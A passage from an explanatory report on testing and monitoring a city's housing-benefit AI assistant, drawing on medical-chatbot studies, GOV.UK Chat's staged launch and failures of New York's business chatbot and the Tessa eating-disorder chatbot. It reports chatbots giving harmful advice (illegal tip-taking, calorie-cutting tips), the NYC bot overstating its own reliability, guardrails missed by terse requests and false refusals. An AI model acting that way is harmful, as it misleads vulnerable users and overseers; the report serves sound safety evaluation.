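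Small differences in wording also changed the model's advice. Two people described the symptoms of the brain bleed in very similar messages. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Exam questions and simulated patients, the usual substitutes for human testing, did not predict these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which people using the models scored below 20%. Simulated patients did better than real participants, and their success at naming conditions in a scenario was unrelated to how real participants did on it. The simulated patients were also far too consistent. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one.

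The experiment has limits. The participants were not ill, and people in pain might describe their symptoms more fully or less fully. An answer counted as correct if it included any one relevant condition, which favours longer lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher when tested alone, but do not assume that the people using them will do better.

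Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with real users and 2026 models. The nearest evidence comes from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which compared 31 language models playing customers with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated customers gave more information at the start than the people did, objected less when things went wrong and often rated the service more favourably. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) tests whether recent models ask key questions before answering, which would address the incomplete opening messages, but it doesn't involve real users.

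Tests without users can also make a system look worse than it is. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave ChatGPT Health 60 written cases with four possible levels of care. It recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases suited to staying at home, according to *CARE-Bench* (2026). *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reran all 60 cases on six leading models, varying whether the message read like a patient's and whether the model had to choose from fixed answers. The paper attributes part of the measured failure to the test's format.

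Tests of how a system handles out-of-scope advice are more likely to overstate its safety than to understate it. A test message about the eviction settlement mentions the offer, the deadline and the court case, which help the guardrail recognise the request as out of scope. A real resident may write only "landlord wants me out by 30th, ok?" The assistant could read this as a question about the benefit and reply that moving is fine as long as the resident reports the new address.

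The city can use Bean and colleagues' method on a smaller scale. It would give volunteers a one-page story about a tenant with a settlement offer, have half of them use the assistant and the other half their usual sources, and ask everyone what they would do next. The comparison group is worth the expense. If 40% of the assistant's users would sign without calling a lawyer, the city needs to know whether the figure would have been 20% or 60% without the assistant.

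### Releasing in stages

GOV.UK Chat was released to the public in stages. The first three phases took place inside government and included an exercise in which officials tried to break the system, according to the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). A dozen outside users then tried it, and after that 1,000 were invited. The table shows the later stages, with figures from the Government Digital Service and its launch announcement, *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The last two columns assume that 2% of requests are out of scope, the illustrative figure used for the housing assistant, to show what a city could learn from stages of this size.

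| Stage | Users | Questions | Out-of-scope requests at 2% | Failure rate still possible if none fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website pilot | 10,136 | 23,838 | 477 | 0.6% |
| App pilot, four weeks | 641 | 2,670 | 53 | 5.6% |
| Unannounced launch in the app, from 26 March 2026 | Over 7,800 | Over 15,000 | 300 | 1% |

The full launch was on 14 May. A pilot with a few hundred users can show that people misunderstand the assistant, but it includes too few out-of-scope requests to show that the safeguards work. If a fifth of out-of-scope requests are close to the assistant's subject, even the unannounced launch would include only about 60 of these. If the safeguards handled all 60 correctly, that would rule out a failure rate above about 5% for such requests.

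Early stages are still useful because they change the design. In the website pilot, some people phrased questions in ways the system could not answer with confidence, so the team had it ask clarifying questions. The pilots used several methods, including week-long diaries kept by 15 users and 99 sessions in which people attempted five timed tasks.

The published results are good. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, and assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for published guidance. The user ratings are weaker evidence. In a survey of app users, 73% found the system useful, but the app study lists only 45 responses, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 59% to 84%. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of safety. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people enjoyed searching with a language model more even when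 their decisions were less accurate.

### What failed in deployed chatbots

GOV.UK Chat's 90% is an average over all topics. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), from a British group that explains tax to people on low incomes, describes a small test in May. The chatbot handled a question about bank interest well. Asked about giving a house to a sister, it said that no capital gains tax would be due, although such a gift can be taxable. When asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to repay a heating payment, it began with an unqualified "No" and only later mentioned that total income matters. A person with other income who read only the first line would be misled.

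Tax is within the system's scope, so the failure was in the answers themselves. Outsiders who knew the subject found it by asking ordinary questions. LITRG's sample was too small to estimate an error rate, but it suggests that the city should report accuracy by topic and grade the first sentence of each answer separately.

New York City's chatbot for business owners failed more seriously. The city launched it in October 2023, promising trusted information from more than 2,000 city web pages. On 29 March 2024 journalists reported that it had told businesses they could take workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal there. It had also told landlords they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. These errors were on basic questions about its own subject, and a test set of a few dozen questions would probably have caught the problem.

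The city responded within days by adding a warning not to treat the bot's answers as legal or professional advice. The page already had a warning that the bot might produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content". The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) describes a reporter asking the bot whether it could be used for professional business advice. It replied, "Yes, you can use this bot for professional business advice." The new warning was on the page, but evidently nobody had made the model's answers consistent with it. Testers can find this fault by asking an assistant what it is for and whether its advice is reliable.

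Stanley and Lettie note that officials also later described the launch as a test period. The city improved some of the chatbot's answers, appeared to narrow the permitted questions and made visitors accept its limitations before using it. By then a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, considered it "functionally unusable". The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026, after reportedly spending nearly $600,000 on its foundations alone, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

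Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, was carefully tested but failed after someone changed it. Researchers wrote its replies in advance. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team read transcripts every month for half a year, covering up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. Some exchanges were alarming. When Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, one answered "When I was underweight and could see my bones", and Tessa praised the reply. The team replaced such praise with neutral wording. It found only a few minor errors in the 26,305 of those comments that it reviewed from 10 March 2020 onward, after many changes.

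The reviewers spent at most 60 hours reading in total, which is little time for what they found. But each covered at least 33 lines a minute, fast enough to miss subtle problems.

In 2022 Cass, the company that ran the chatbot Tessa, added a feature that could generate new answers. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), the American charity that offered Tessa, says it never knew of the change and would not have approved it. Cass says the contract covered the change. In late May 2023, as NEDA was closing its human helpline, a woman who had recovered from an eating disorder tried Tessa. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Tessa suggested that she lose one to two pounds a week and cut 500 to 1,000 calories a day. NEDA disabled the chatbot within a day of receiving her screenshots.

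*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it already used an AI algorithm to judge the tone of users' messages. This is fair, but choosing among approved replies is much less risky than writing new ones. The earlier test results no longer applied once the system could generate text. A general safety filter might not have helped, since the advice is ordinary for most people and harmful mainly to the people Tessa was meant to serve.

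Complaints had begun earlier, in October 2022, when the director of another eating-disorder charity reported that Tessa was urging people to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. Cass says that this text was scripted, and the researchers deny writing it. Somebody quickly removed the wording, but a wider review then might have uncovered the new feature seven months before the scandal. The housing assistant's contract should therefore require the supplier to announce every change to the model, the prompt or the features, and all the tests should be rerun after each one.

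### Sampling the logs

After launch, staff have to read real conversations, but a purely random sample is an inefficient way to find advice requests that the guardrail missed. At its middle setting, the guardrail lets through 97,220 messages a month, of which about 200 are out of scope, so a random sample of 500 would contain about one.

Staff can find more out-of-scope requests by sampling heavily where they are likely. Suppose 5,000 of the messages mention courts, notices, medicines or investments, and reviewers read 500 of these. If they find 15 out-of-scope requests, the group probably contains about 150. They should also read 500 of the other 92,220 messages, because a list of suspicious words cannot catch a request that nobody anticipated. Even if they find none there, that group could still contain about 550 by the rule of three.

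Reading these 1,000 conversations at a minute each would take about 17 hours a month. The conversations will include details of people's health, debts and court cases, so the city should remove names and addresses before the review and limit who can read them. Every new kind of failure that reviewers find belongs in the test set.

### Signs to watch in use

Automatic counts can show a change within days, but most changes have more than one possible cause. The quickest way to tell the causes apart is to run a fixed part of the test set every night. If its results change, something in the system has changed; otherwise, residents are probably asking different questions.

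| Sign | Change | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Rises | A model update, a stricter threshold, or news that brings in questions on another subject |
| Refusal rate | Falls | A weaker prompt or model, a guardrail that has stopped running, or a clearer notice above the text box |
| Share of messages flagged | Rises while refusals stay level | More messages that the guardrail redirects instead of blocking |
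| Share of messages flagged | Stays level while refusals rise | A model that has become more cautious |
| Clicks on referrals | Fall | A broken link, a less visible design, or residents who have learned to ignore the warning |
| Residents rephrasing a question after a refusal | Rises | False refusals, or people trying to get round the scope rules |
| Complaints | Rise | Wrong answers, false refusals, or referrals to services that do not pick up |

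The city also needs to know how much these numbers vary by chance. Its guardrail flags 2,780 of 100,000 messages a month, or about 93 a day. With random variation alone, most days would have between about 74 and 111 flags. A day with 105 flags needs no explanation, but a week at 60 flags a day suggests that part of the guardrail has failed.

Clicks on a referral show interest but don't measure how many residents get help, because some will phone the legal-aid office without clicking and others will click and find no appointment. The office could ask callers how they heard of it and send the city a monthly count, which would help estimate how many people reach help after a referral.

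Complaints are the least complete of these signs, since a resident who gave up a good defence in court on the assistant's advice may never learn that the advice was wrong. A month without complaints is therefore only weak evidence that the assistant is safe. Staff should investigate any complaint about legal or medical advice the same day. They should send the resident's message to the assistant again several times, search the logs for similar messages and find out which layers let the answer through. They also need the authority to switch the assistant off, or at least restrict it to approved answers, under conditions the city sets before launch. NEDA disabled Tessa within a day of seeing the screenshots, but New York's chatbot stayed online for about 22 months after journalists published its errors.
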